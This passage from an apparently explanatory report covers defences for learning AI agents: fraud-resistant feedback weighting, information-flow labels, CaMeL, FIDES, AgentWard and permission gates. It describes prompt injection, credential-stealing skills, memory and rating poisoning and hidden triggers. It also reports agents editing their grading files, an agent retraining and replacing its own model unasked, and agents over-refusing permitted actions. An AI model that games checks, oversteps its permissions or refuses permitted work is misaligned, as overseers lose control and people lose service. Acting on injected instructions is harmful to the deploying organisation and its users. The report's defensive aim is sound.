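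The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect. In a system that keeps learning, a false rating can change the weights and affect hundreds of later claims, and Resnick and Sami leave this delayed damage to future work. The retailer also checks few ratings. With 20 audits for every 1,000 ratings, someone who rated one decision a week would wait about 50 weeks on average for a check. Earned influence is therefore better suited to support staff who correct hundreds of decisions than to customers who rate one or two.

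### One person, many accounts

These methods all count accounts, but only people can have preferences or expertise. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proves that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one person or machine can always create several of them, except under unrealistic conditions.

Suppose a website makes each new account solve a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for an hour. Someone with 50 computers can open 50 accounts in that hour. Unless the site tests all its accounts at the same time, one computer can open any number by solving the puzzles one after another. Letting existing users vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because if each new account needs three vouchers, an attacker with three accounts can approve as many more as they like. Douceur's conditions for preventing the attack include nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous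 checks across the whole system, which he considers impractical on a large scale.

Douceur's result doesn't rule out a defense for the retailer, because the retailer can act as a central authority. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. The retailer would probably rely on payment cards, phone numbers or addresses, and therefore on outside organizations such as banks and phone companies. Douceur warns that a change in such an outside system can unintentionally undermine security. For example, if banks began to give each customer unlimited virtual card numbers, a person could open many accounts even if the retailer allowed only one account per card.

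Even an imperfect check can make fake accounts more expensive, but this deters an attacker only if an account costs more than its influence is worth. If the retailer accepts feedback only from paying customers and its cheapest item costs £5, the panel's four fake accounts cost £20. But raising the limit from £40 to £60 lets a fraudster take up to £20 more with each unchecked claim, so a single claim could recover the £20 spent on the accounts.

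### How much each party should count

Even when the retailer knows who is behind each account, it must still decide how much weight to give each person. The weights can change the result even if nobody cheats. If the retailer counts finance's report three times because finance bears the losses, the reports become £20, £20, £20, £30, £40, £50 and £60, and the median falls from £40 to £30. The parties still gain nothing by exaggerating if the retailer fixes the weights beforehand, so they have more reason to argue about the weights.

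Equal weighting is reasonable when people are choosing between preferences and the decision affects them about equally, as with the tone of the agent's messages. It also prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming to deserve extra weight. But the retailer still has to decide whether to weight people or groups equally. With 1,000 customers and three auditors, one vote per person gives the auditors almost no say, while one vote per group gives each auditor about 333 times as much weight as a customer.

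Expertise deserves more weight when the question is factual. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is actually Harrisburg. If people make independent judgments between two answers, and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for each judgment is

ln(p/(1 − p)).

An auditor who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a customer who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one auditor outweighs seven customers but not eight. Almost all of the refund agent's customers like refunds, and because they share this bias, the weights overstate their collective reliability. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that learns over time which labeller is most accurate and adjusts the weights. It can give experts more weight without relying on job titles,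 but only where the retailer can check who was right.

People with a larger stake have a claim to more influence even if they know no more than others. A wrongly refused refund may matter much more to a customer who can't afford another kettle than to one who can. Ignoring such differences lets a majority with little at stake override people who could suffer serious harm. But asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate, and using the amount of money involved favours wealthy customers. The retailer should therefore judge each party's stake from facts the party can't easily change, such as whether a policy prevents blind customers from making a claim at all.

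Formal authority comes from responsibility for the decision, not from the number of people who agree. If the law entitles a customer to a refund, a majority of ratings should not remove that right. A finance director may also have the authority to cap the retailer's losses, though the director's opinion isn't evidence that a particular kettle was intact. The retailer could let those with authority set a permitted range and the other parties choose within it. If the range were £25 to £45, the honest parties' median of £40 would be allowed, and the four fake accounts could raise the limit only to £45.

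## Security levels for data, learned state and permissions

Voting weights limit how much each party's feedback counts, but not where it goes. Even a rating with very little weight enters the same model that decides everyone else's claims. Multi-level security restricts where data can go by giving each piece a level, with fixed rules for what data at that level may influence and who may see it.

A system with several defences, such as a filter on incoming messages and a separate check on payments, has layered defence. People sometimes say such a system has security levels, but it may have none. A level normally depends on where a message came from, whereas a filter estimates whether the message is dangerous.

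### Secrecy, integrity and approved procedures

Bell and LaPadula set out the standard rules for secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), when the US Air Force wanted to keep data of different classifications on one computer. A program may read data at its own level or below, and write at its own level or above. The restriction on writing guards against a program that someone has tampered with, which could otherwise copy secrets into public files without its user noticing.

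Biba reversed both rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. In a looser version, a program may read anything, but reading less trustworthy data lowers its own level to match.

Clark and Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses need a different model, because they worry more about fraud and error than about secrets. In this model, staff can change important records only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it. The retailer's refund procedure could look up the order, pay the card the customer used, and enter the payment in the ledger. A customer's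 claim would get into those records only if a procedure had checked and accepted it.

### How learning spreads the strictest label

The retailer might label its data as follows, with 3 as the highest integrity level.

| Material | Integrity level | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's claim and rating | 1 | Ann, staff, auditors |
| Ben's claim and rating | 1 | Ben, staff, auditors |
| Staff correction | 2 | Staff, auditors |
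| Audit result | 3 | Auditors |
| Returns policy | 3 | Everyone |

When the agent derives something from several sources, the cautious rule is

integrity of result = lowest integrity of any source,

readers of result = people who may read every source.

If the retailer trains one model on all five rows, the model has integrity level 1 and only the auditors may see what it produces. Leaving out the audit result and the staff correction doesn't help much, because Ann can't read Ben's claim and Ben can't read Ann's, so a model trained on both isn't allowed to reply to either of them. If the retailer requires level 3 for anything that triggers a payment, the model can't pay claims.

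The rule ignores quantity, so one customer rating among a million audit results lowers the model's integrity as far as a million ratings would. This is crude, but nobody can tell from the weights which decisions a particular rating has affected. As the system keeps learning, each new source can lower the model's integrity further or shrink its list of readers, and the rule never reverses either change.

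### Separate models and memories

The retailer could train separate models on data from different security levels. One model could learn from customer ratings how to word replies, and another could learn from audits which claims to pay. A false rating could then make the agent's replies ruder, but it could not affect which claims the agent pays. The payment model would learn more slowly, because 20 audits a week provide 1,040 examples a year, compared with 52,000 from ratings.

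Separate memories for each customer would keep Ann's address out of Ben's replies, but they would also prevent the agent from using Ann's experience with a bad courier to help Ben. The rules for integrity and secrecy can conflict. The integrity rules would allow the reply model to learn from audit results, which are more trustworthy than ratings, but the secrecy rules would forbid it because customers will read the replies.

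Even a payment model trained only on audits has to read the claim it is deciding, which is at level 1. Both the people who supplied the training data and the person who submitted the claim can influence the decision, so the weights and the input each need their own label.

### Endorsement

An operator can also raise an item's level after checking it. For example, an employee could compare 50 of Northway's delivery records with its vans' positions, then endorse the agent's note about the courier at level 2 and record the evidence. Automatic screening of memory entries is too unreliable to be the only check. The endorsement should cover only the exact text the employee checked. If the agent later merges the note with three unchecked ones, the merged note should drop back to level 1.

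Finding no false ratings in a small sample is poor evidence that the whole batch is free of poisoned ratings and can be endorsed. If 30 of the week's 1,000 ratings are false and the auditors check 20 at random, they have about a 54% chance of finding none. New weights are even harder to endorse, because nobody can read them and the retailer has to rely on tests before release.

Who endorses data or an update matters as much as how they do it. Clark and Wilson's reasoning implies that the engineer who wants an update shouldn't also approve it. The agent shouldn't endorse its own notes either, since an attacker who influenced a note may also have influenced the agent's judgement of it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a small programming language for AI agents in which endorsement is an explicit operation and programs can test labels while they run, for instance before a sensitive action.

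### Controlled release

For confidentiality, the matching exception is a controlled release, in which the operator allows some information derived from private data to leave. The retailer could let a model trained on private claims send Ann its decision, the amount and a reason from a fixed list, but no free-form text.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if someone asks enough questions. Suppose the agent pays claims up to a secret limit without checking them, and the limit is a whole number of pounds from £1 to £64. If a customer can tell whether the agent checked a claim, each claim can halve the range of possible limits, so six claims are enough to find the limit. Checking some claims below the limit at random would slow this down. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that researchers in quantitative information-flow control measure how much information escapes instead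 of treating every leak as equally bad.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and enforces rules like these while a program runs. Designs that apply it to language-model agents often start from Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but can't use tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that applies this idea strictly. The trusted model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside data. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. A malicious email can change the values the program handles, but it can't add a step.

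FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. Each tool result carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The agent's context, meaning everything currently in the model's input, takes the combined label of its contents. Before each tool call, fixed code compares the labels with a policy, which might allow a payment only in a trusted context, or a message only if every recipient may read all the data it is based on.

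One untrusted email would normally stop the agent from doing anything important afterwards. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, and can restrict the answer to yes or no or a choice from a list. The policy may then endorse the answer, accepting it even though it came from untrusted text, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into so little content.

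For the refund agent, the isolated model could read the customer's message and choose "broken", "missing" or "unwanted". The planning model would take the price and the card from the order record, so a hidden instruction to pay £500 into another account could not change the amount or the destination. A dishonest customer could still write that a working kettle is broken. FIDES limits how much information an outsider can pass to the planning model, but it does not limit how much money depends on that information. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, which is enough to obtain £40.

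The retailer would also have to label its customers' messages as untrusted. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's messages as trusted because the agent in their examples works for the user, but the refund agent works for the retailer.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The figures for successful attacks exclude cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had miscounted. The remaining columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

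| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered only a small part of the drop in task completion caused by the checks. With OpenAI's o1, which plans better than the model used for these results, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old now, and the checks may reduce task completion less with newer ones.

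The checks provided the guarantee, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without them and none succeeded with them. But that result also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a retailer has no such list of attacks. If it forgot that customers can edit the delivery instructions on an order, the system would treat an attacker's text in that field as if the retailer had written it. Costa and colleagues also didn't count attacks that altered the agent's text, for example by making a summary false, but didn't change its actions or reveal secrets.

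Many of the banking failures were by design. The tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want. The refund agent faces this problem with every claim because its job is to act on what strangers write.

In one case, FIDES allowed an agent to act for a poor reason. A user had asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, but the amounts counted as trusted, so the model picked a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The action broke no rule because the policy checks which data influenced a decision, not whether the decision was sensible.

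### From research to products

Microsoft (2026) released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. When an action breaks a policy, the system can block it or ask a person. In Microsoft's example, an assistant reads an email from Priya with sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures. Only the assistant's user, Alex, may receive a reply based on both emails, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. The assistant could send him the reply if Priya had copied him on her email.

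The coding version labels files from private repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This is a sensible starting point, but an agent that learns could read a false claim in a public repository and save it as a lesson in a private one. It might then retrieve the lesson later with a trusted label. The system can prevent this only if it keeps the original label with the stored text.

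### Context, memory and weights

Costa and colleagues' formal model attaches labels to stored data. When a tool writes to storage, the new data takes the combined label of everything that influenced the write. A note the agent wrote after reading an untrusted claim would therefore stay untrusted in later sessions. The AgentDojo tests didn't measure this kind of learning. *SPA* (2026) applies the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules to agents that persist across requests, which is closer to the refund agent's situation.

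FIDES doesn't cover weight updates. Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trustworthy, which no longer holds if the retailer retrains the planning model on customer ratings. Suppose the perfume ring's ratings have taught the model to pay every claim for missing perfume. If the context contains only trusted order records and the isolated model's answer "missing", the policy allows the payment, because no label shows that the ring's ratings shaped the model's preference. The retailer could also label the weights and combine that label with the label of every output, but one untrusted rating would then block all payments again.

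Another gap in the confidentiality guarantee is that it covers data that passes directly into a message or a file, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, as in the example of the secret limit. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because blocking such inferences would rule out too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that the protection is weakest where data can also act as instructions, and that an attacker can leak data efficiently through the agent's choice of actions. Both points seem right, and the gap matters more when an outsider can provoke and observe many actions.

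Other researchers have tried to restrict agents less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a secondary model use tools even if it handles outside data, which the Dual LLM pattern forbids. After the model reads an untrusted web page, its label changes, and it can no longer write to places that require trusted data.

### Layered defence in AgentWard

*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes the layered approach, dividing an agent's operation into five stages and protecting each with a different method. The prototype is an extension to OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that can install skills, keep memories and run commands.

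| Stage | What the prototype looks for |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Malicious skills and unsafe settings |
| Input | Planted instructions in the results from tools |
| Memory | Suspicious changes to memory files |
| Decision | Responses that a language model judges unsafe |
| Execution | Commands that match dangerous patterns |

The layers share warnings about possible threats. In one of two case studies, a user installs a skill that is described as harmless but contains disguised instructions to steal credentials. The scan at initialisation finds a mismatch, but the result is uncertain, so it records a warning. When the agent later plans to read a sensitive file, the decision layer compares the plan with the user's request and the warning, and the execution layer blocks the action. In the other case, a web page is designed to insert a malicious instruction into the agent's memory file,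 and the memory layer stops the change before it can affect a later session.

These cases show that software can connect the five checks in a working agent. Zhang and colleagues chose them to demonstrate the design rather than as an exhaustive benchmark, and they don't report success rates, false alarm rates or overhead. The prototype therefore doesn't show how many attacks would get through, or whether five layers work better than the best two.

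Adding layers helps more if they fail for different reasons. If each of the five layers missed 20% of attacks independently, only about 3 attacks in 10,000 would get past all five. But if 5% of attacks used a disguise that fooled every layer, at least 5% would get through. This is why Zhang and colleagues use different methods at each stage. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocked 2% of justified claims independently, the five together would block about 77 of the 800 justified claims that the retailer receives each week.

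*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no defence strategy that did well on scalability, resistance to attack, cost and coverage together. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computation. Most defences dealt with injected instructions, and poisoning received less attention.

AgentWard has a similar bias. Its memory layer deals with one update channel and its skill scan deals with another, but none of the five stages covers retraining the model on ratings. Zhang and colleagues also propose that the layers learn from past attacks, so that an attack detected late helps the earlier layers recognise similar ones. This would give the defence an update channel of its own. An attacker could submit obvious frauds worded like honest claims about kettles, hoping the system would start to block the honest ones.

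### Permissions that learning can't change

Another approach lets the agent learn anything but fixes what it may do. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) start with a written statement of the agent's purpose, its forbidden actions and the most authority it may use. Software calculates the statement's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Anyone can recalculate the hash when the agent starts and confirm that the statement is the one the operator approved. The hash does not cover the agent's weights, memories and skills, which can change freely.

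A gate outside the learned state determines the effect of every action the agent proposes, such as reading a secret or changing a policy. It allows the action only if the statement permits that effect. The gate ignores the agent's own description of the action, so it treats an edit labelled "update value" as tampering if the edit would change the file used to grade the agent's work.

The gate also has to check combinations of actions. The refund agent may need permission to look up an address and to send a message, but not to send Ann's address to Ben. Qin and colleagues therefore add an effect that neither action has alone: the flow of protected data to an outside destination. They prove that an agent can keep adding and combining skills without exceeding its permissions, provided the gate detects the effects of every basic skill and every such interaction.

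Their main theorem says that over n checks,

P(any action exceeds the permissions) ≤ m(n) + b + f,

where m(n) is the chance that the gate underestimates at least one effect, b is the chance that an action gets around the gate, and f is the chance that someone substitutes a false statement with a matching hash. Nothing the agent has learned appears in the bound. A badly poisoned agent may propose forbidden actions all day, but the gate judges each one as it would have on the first day. Only the operator can widen the permissions, by signing a new statement, which changes the hash.

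The theorem assumes that the learned parts of the agent can't write to the statement, the gate or the store of signatures. Under this assumption, the proof is short, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result is true almost by definition. The theorem is useful because it moves the security problem from a changing model to a fixed gate.

### Whether the gate recognises effects

Qin and colleagues tested two small open models on programming tasks where the agent could edit any file. When repeatedly told that its code was still failing, each model tried to change the file that graded it in all 12 runs of its hardest task. Across all tasks, the rates were 27% and 31%. None of these attempts produced a passing result. With the gate, no forbidden edit took place. The gate blocks such edits by design, so this result shows that the software worked as intended but doesn't estimate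 how often a gate fails.

The test of the gate itself is more informative. The researchers tried eight ways of disguising an action on each of four forbidden effects, giving 32 attacks. A gate that checked names let through 75% of them. One that identified the file a command referred to let through 25%. When the gate also traced the file that the program actually opened, it let through none. The results followed the same pattern for all four effects, so the test in effect covers only eight disguises, and an attacker may know others. Qin and colleagues say that no method can be sound for every possible action.

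A very small error rate can matter over a long period. If the gate had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of misclassifying each action, the chance of at least one mistake in the refund agent's 52,000 decisions a year would be about 41%.

Files are also easier to classify than refunds. Software can detect which file a program opens, but the effect of a £40 refund depends on whether the customer's kettle was broken. The gate permits both honest and fraudulent refunds because it can't distinguish them.

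### Harm within the permissions

In the earlier example, honest ratings taught the refund agent to refund everyone, which cost the retailer £8,000 a week in unjustified payments. If the agent has permission to pay refunds of up to £40, all those payments are authorised, so the theorem holds despite the loss.

The retailer could add a weekly limit of £32,000, enough for all 800 justified claims. But an agent that pays everyone in order of arrival would reach the limit after 800 claims, about 160 of them unjustified. The limit would reduce the weekly loss to £6,400, but about 160 customers would not get money they were owed, because permissions can limit the total cost of a bad policy without correcting it.

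Memory can introduce such a policy unnoticed. *Governable Individuals*, a companion essay (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot that learns to grip a flexible glass shelf lower down. If the robot generalises this to overriding its grip limits whenever it is uncertain, it has turned a useful memory into a claim to more authority. The gate should stop the robot from exceeding those limits. But it wouldn't stop the refund agent from turning "Northway records deliveries too early" into "ignore Northway's delivery records", unless the statement of permissions required those records for payment.

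A valid signature doesn't prove that a change is wise. Costa and colleagues warn that people who approve many requests tire and become easier to deceive, and the same could happen to an operator who has to sign for every new skill. The agent can narrow its permissions without a signature, which protects secrecy and integrity but could threaten availability. If an attacker provoked the agent into giving up its permission to pay perfume claims, honest customers would have to wait until the retailer signed to restore it.

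Qin and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn the boundary from their own refusals. The agents wrote a general rule from past refusals and used it on new tasks. Three small models proposed fewer forbidden actions, but the test included only seven new tasks, and scrambling the reasons for the refusals worked as well or better. In a further test, one model avoided 26% of permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones. The agents had apparently learned to be cautious without learning the rule's purpose. A refund agent that learned this way might refuse honest claims, so the results support keeping the boundary outside the learned state.

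### Shields and the Simplex architecture

Engineers placed external limits on learning systems long before language-model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that checks a learner's actions against a formal safety rule and replaces those that would break it. A shield could, for instance, stop a warehouse robot from entering an aisle when a person is there, whatever the robot has learned. Building one requires a model of how actions affect the environment.

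In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complicated controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The complicated controller runs the system while the system is well within safe limits. If the system nears a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover, the simple controller takes over.

Governed individuation also relies on a trusted component that doesn't learn. It adds a public record of which permissions were in force and who changed them, which matters when an operator has to show that an agent is still the one it approved. *Governable Individuals* criticises shields for lacking such an identity and history. The criticism is fair for questions of responsibility, but an identity and history don't make the gate better at preventing harm. Qin and colleagues developed the competing system and disclose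 their interest in it.

Unlike a gate alone, Simplex has a safe action ready when it overrides the learner. Refusing a command is often harmless in an office program, but a robot that stops halfway through lifting a box may drop it. The retailer's simple controller could be a rule that pays when the warehouse has received the item and sends every other claim to staff. The retailer could switch to this rule when audits find too many unjustified refunds. The comparison is limited because the retailer may never recover a payment to a fraudster, whereas a plane can recover from a bad turn. The retailer therefore has to switch before losses build up, which it can't do if audit results arrive a month late.

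### Learning across organisations

Retailers might want to train a shared fraud detector without showing each other their customers' claims. Stoica and colleagues described banks and hospitals with the same wish and suggested hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor where a program can work on data that even the machine's operating system can't read. Another computer can verify that the enclave is running the expected program. The retailers must still trust that program, and the enclave doesn't prevent it from training on false ratings. Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other, but Stoica and colleagues found that it has a high overhead for work as complex as training a model.

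The finished detector could still reveal something about its training data through its answers. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that for any set of possible outputs,

P(output with a given record) ≤ eᵇ × P(output without it).

With b at 0.1, one customer's record can make an output at most about 10% more likely. The limit also applies to false records, so it restricts the effect of a single poisoned rating. But it weakens quickly for groups, since 30 colluding customers could make an output up to e³, or about 20, times more likely. Retraining also weakens it. If the retailers retrain every week on data that includes the same customer's record, the weekly values of b add up to 5.2 over a year, and that record could make an output up to about 180 times more likely. Stronger noise would reduce this effect but make the detector less accurate. Stoica and colleagues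 suggest concentrating the protection on recent data where older data has become less sensitive, as with auction bids, though a customer's address may stay sensitive for years.

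## Testing, accepting and reversing updates

Labels and permissions limit what a bad update can do, but the retailer still has to decide whether to release each update. An update gate is the set of tests and approvals that a change must pass before it affects live decisions. Suppose feedback from the first week of March suggests that the refund agent should ask for photographs more often. With a cautious gate, that change could take more than four months to reach every customer.

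### From collection to release

When the retailer collects the week's feedback, it records who supplied each rating, which claim it concerned and which version of the agent made the decision. It then quarantines the feedback for a month, the time audits take, in a store that the training program can't read. During that month, returned kettles arrive, banks report stolen cards, and accounts that seemed unrelated may turn out to share an address.

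Engineers then train a candidate, a copy of the agent that learns from the checked feedback while the live agent stays unchanged. They test it offline on old claims that auditors have settled, then let it decide a random 10% of new claims. During this trial, the auditors check all 100 of its decisions each week, five times their usual number. If the results are good, someone who didn't work on the candidate approves it. After release, the retailer keeps monitoring it and can roll it back to an earlier version.

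| Step | Time | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1 week | Ratings with no matching order | False ratings from real customers |
| Quarantine | 4 weeks | Fraud that later evidence exposes | Fraud that leaves no evidence, such as "missing" perfume |
| Training | 1 day | Training runs that fail | Errors in the feedback |
| Offline tests | 2 days | Lost skills and known frauds | New kinds of claim, and how customers will react |
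| Trial | 14 weeks, with the last audits | Worse decisions on current claims | Rare failures and hidden triggers |
| Approval | 1 day | Changes nobody asked for | Anything the tests didn't show |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Harm that builds up slowly | Harm that nobody measures |

A 14-week trial delays the benefits of a better agent. If the old agent decides 88% of claims correctly and the candidate 93%, the old agent makes 45 avoidable mistakes a week on the 900 claims outside the trial, or 630 over the 14 weeks. A fraud ring that changed its story every three months would always switch before the agent's update was fully deployed. But if the candidate turned out to be five points worse, the trial would limit the extra mistakes to 5 a week, compared with 50 if the candidate had handled every claim.

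### How many trial decisions are enough

The trial has to be long because a good result could be luck. Suppose the auditors score each decision 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the retailer knows from past audits that the old agent averages 0.88. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers n independent outcomes between 0 and 1. The probability that their observed average exceeds the true average by m or more is at most

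e^(−2nm²).

Setting this to 5% gives the margin of error:

m = √(ln 20/(2n)).

The gate accepts the candidate only if the observed gain is larger than the margin. The table shows what happens when the candidate scores 0.93, a gain of 0.05.

| Trial decisions | Margin | Gain minus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.061 | −0.011 | Keep the old agent |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 | Accept the candidate |

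If the candidate fails at 400 decisions, the evidence is too weak to accept it, but it isn't necessarily worse. A gain of 0.20 needs only 38 decisions, a gain of 0.05 at least 600, and a gain of 0.01 about 15,000. The gate can therefore pass a large improvement quickly, but small ones may never be worth the wait. The retailer also has to fix the length of the trial in advance. If it checked every day and stopped at the first good result, the candidate would have many chances to pass by luck, and the error rate could exceed 5%.

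The baseline may be out of date if the claims have changed since those audits. The retailer could instead audit the old agent on other claims from the same weeks, but then both averages are uncertain. With 1,000 decisions per agent, the margin rises to 0.055, so a gain of 0.05 fails. It would pass with 1,199 per agent.

A busier system collects evidence much faster. At 400 million requests a day, a 1% trial of Cursor's Tab model would cover 1,000 requests in about 22 seconds. However, suggestions to the same programmer aren't independent, and a keypress shows only whether the programmer accepted the code, not whether it worked.

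### Testing a policy on old decisions

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to test a new policy without using it to make decisions. The method reweights the results of past decisions using recorded probabilities of the old policy taking each action.

Suppose the old agent asked for a photograph half the time and otherwise refunded at once, while the candidate would ask 90% of the time. Each past photograph case then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each instant refund counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. If photograph cases scored 0.9 on average and instant refunds 0.7, the estimate for the candidate is

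0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.88.

When a case involves several choices, the weights multiply. Five choices with a weight of 1.8 each give a combined weight of about 19, so a few cases can dominate the estimate. Hoeffding's margin grows with the largest possible value, so it would be about 19 times as wide here. Thomas and colleagues use a different inequality that caps large values. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one.

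The procedure uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. The system accepts the candidate if the lower bound on its performance reaches the baseline, and otherwise keeps the current policy. The split matters because testing two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, can raise the chance of an error to 10%.

In a simulation of a car that has to climb a hill, the method produced a safe improvement from 900 recorded attempts. Thomas and colleagues also tried an approximate bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and sometimes found improvements with as few as 50 attempts. In the hill task, the system wrongly classified a policy as safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%. It made no such errors in a simple grid puzzle or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

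The guarantee holds only if the future resembles the past. Old claims can't show how many new customers easy refunds would attract, so the retailer would still need a trial. The method also assigns no value to actions that the old policy never took. If the old agent never offered phone calls to customers who couldn't take photographs, the estimate for a candidate that offered them would be too low.

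*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a driving system. The system adopts a new policy only if the approximate lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. According to the paper, performance should keep rising as a result. But the rule doesn't allow for error in the current policy's estimate, so if the test data makes that estimate too low, a worse policy can replace the current one.

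### When updates come every week

A 5% risk per update adds up over repeated updates. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ, where δ is the risk per update. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. For 52 weekly updates at 5% each, the corrected bound is 260%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the year's risk at 5%, the retailer would have to limit the risk per update to about 0.1%. In the Hoeffding test, this raises the margin at 1,000 decisions from 0.039 to 0.059. The candidate with a gain of 0.05 would then fail, and the retailer would need 1,390 decisions to accept it.

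Repeatedly selecting candidates with the same offline tests also favours those that happen to suit the tests. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe a system that ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. The model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest, against 0.87 for the best human entry. However, the system found that its development score had stopped tracking outside results in the model's weakest subject. An internal score can therefore become uninformative even without an attacker. The refund agent's engineers could guard against this by keeping some settled claims out of every round until the final test.

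### How a bad update can pass

The statistics protect the retailer from being misled by chance, but not from measuring the wrong thing. In the earlier example, refunding everyone raised the average rating from 3.9 to 4.6 stars. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a rise from 0.725 to 0.90, and a gate that used ratings would accept the update after 49 trial decisions. Audits would show that the share of correct decisions had fallen from 88% to 80%. OpenAI's live comparison before the GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew, had a similar weakness.

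If the gate uses the same ratings as the training, an attacker can poison both. Suppose a new candidate recognises the perfume ring's false claims and refuses them. The average rating from honest customers with missing perfume rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but the ring's falls from 1 to 0. Because the ring supplies half the ratings on these claims, the overall average drops from 0.85 to 0.40 and the gate rejects a good update. A longer trial would only add more ratings with the same bias, making the wrong result look more certain. The retailer therefore needs to base the test on trusted reference data, such as audits.

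Hidden triggers are a problem even for a gate with perfect evidence. If a trigger phrase occurs at random in one claim in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 claims includes it is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The retailer would need about 30,000 claims for a 95% chance of including the trigger phrase once, which would take nearly six years at 100 claims a week. Even then, one wrong payment would hardly change the average. An attacker who controls the phrase can also wait until the trial ends to use it. Permissions that limit every payment still apply when the trigger appears, whatever the agent has learned.

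### Who may start an update

An attacker may be able to affect the timing of updates as well as their content. If a drift alarm automatically starts retraining, the perfume ring can plant false ratings and then stage a surge of unusual claims, so that the agent learns from the ratings before anyone audits them. A fixed schedule prevents this but delays the response to real emergencies. The retailer could instead have a person decide whether to retrain when the alarm goes off.

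The learning system may start the update itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports that a coding agent asked to do routine maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. An agent that can edit training data, start training and release the result can bypass every test in the gate. The refund agent should therefore have none of these permissions, and no single employee should have all of them.

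Rollback needs protection too, because an older version may have weaknesses that a later one fixed. If the agent learned in May to recognise forged tracking pages, a fraud ring could flood it with complaints in June to try to trigger an automatic rollback to April's version. But rollback also has to be fast. One compromise is to let an alarm switch the agent to a simple backup rule, as in the Simplex architecture, and require a person to choose which version to restore.

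### Removing what the agent should not have learned

Suppose the auditors discover at the end of week 20 that the perfume ring has supplied 30 false ratings a week since week 9. The retailer could restore a snapshot (a saved copy of the agent) from the end of week 8. This takes minutes and removes everything the model learned from the ring, but it also removes everything else the model learned in those 12 weeks. It works only if the retailer knows when the attack began and has kept a copy from before then.

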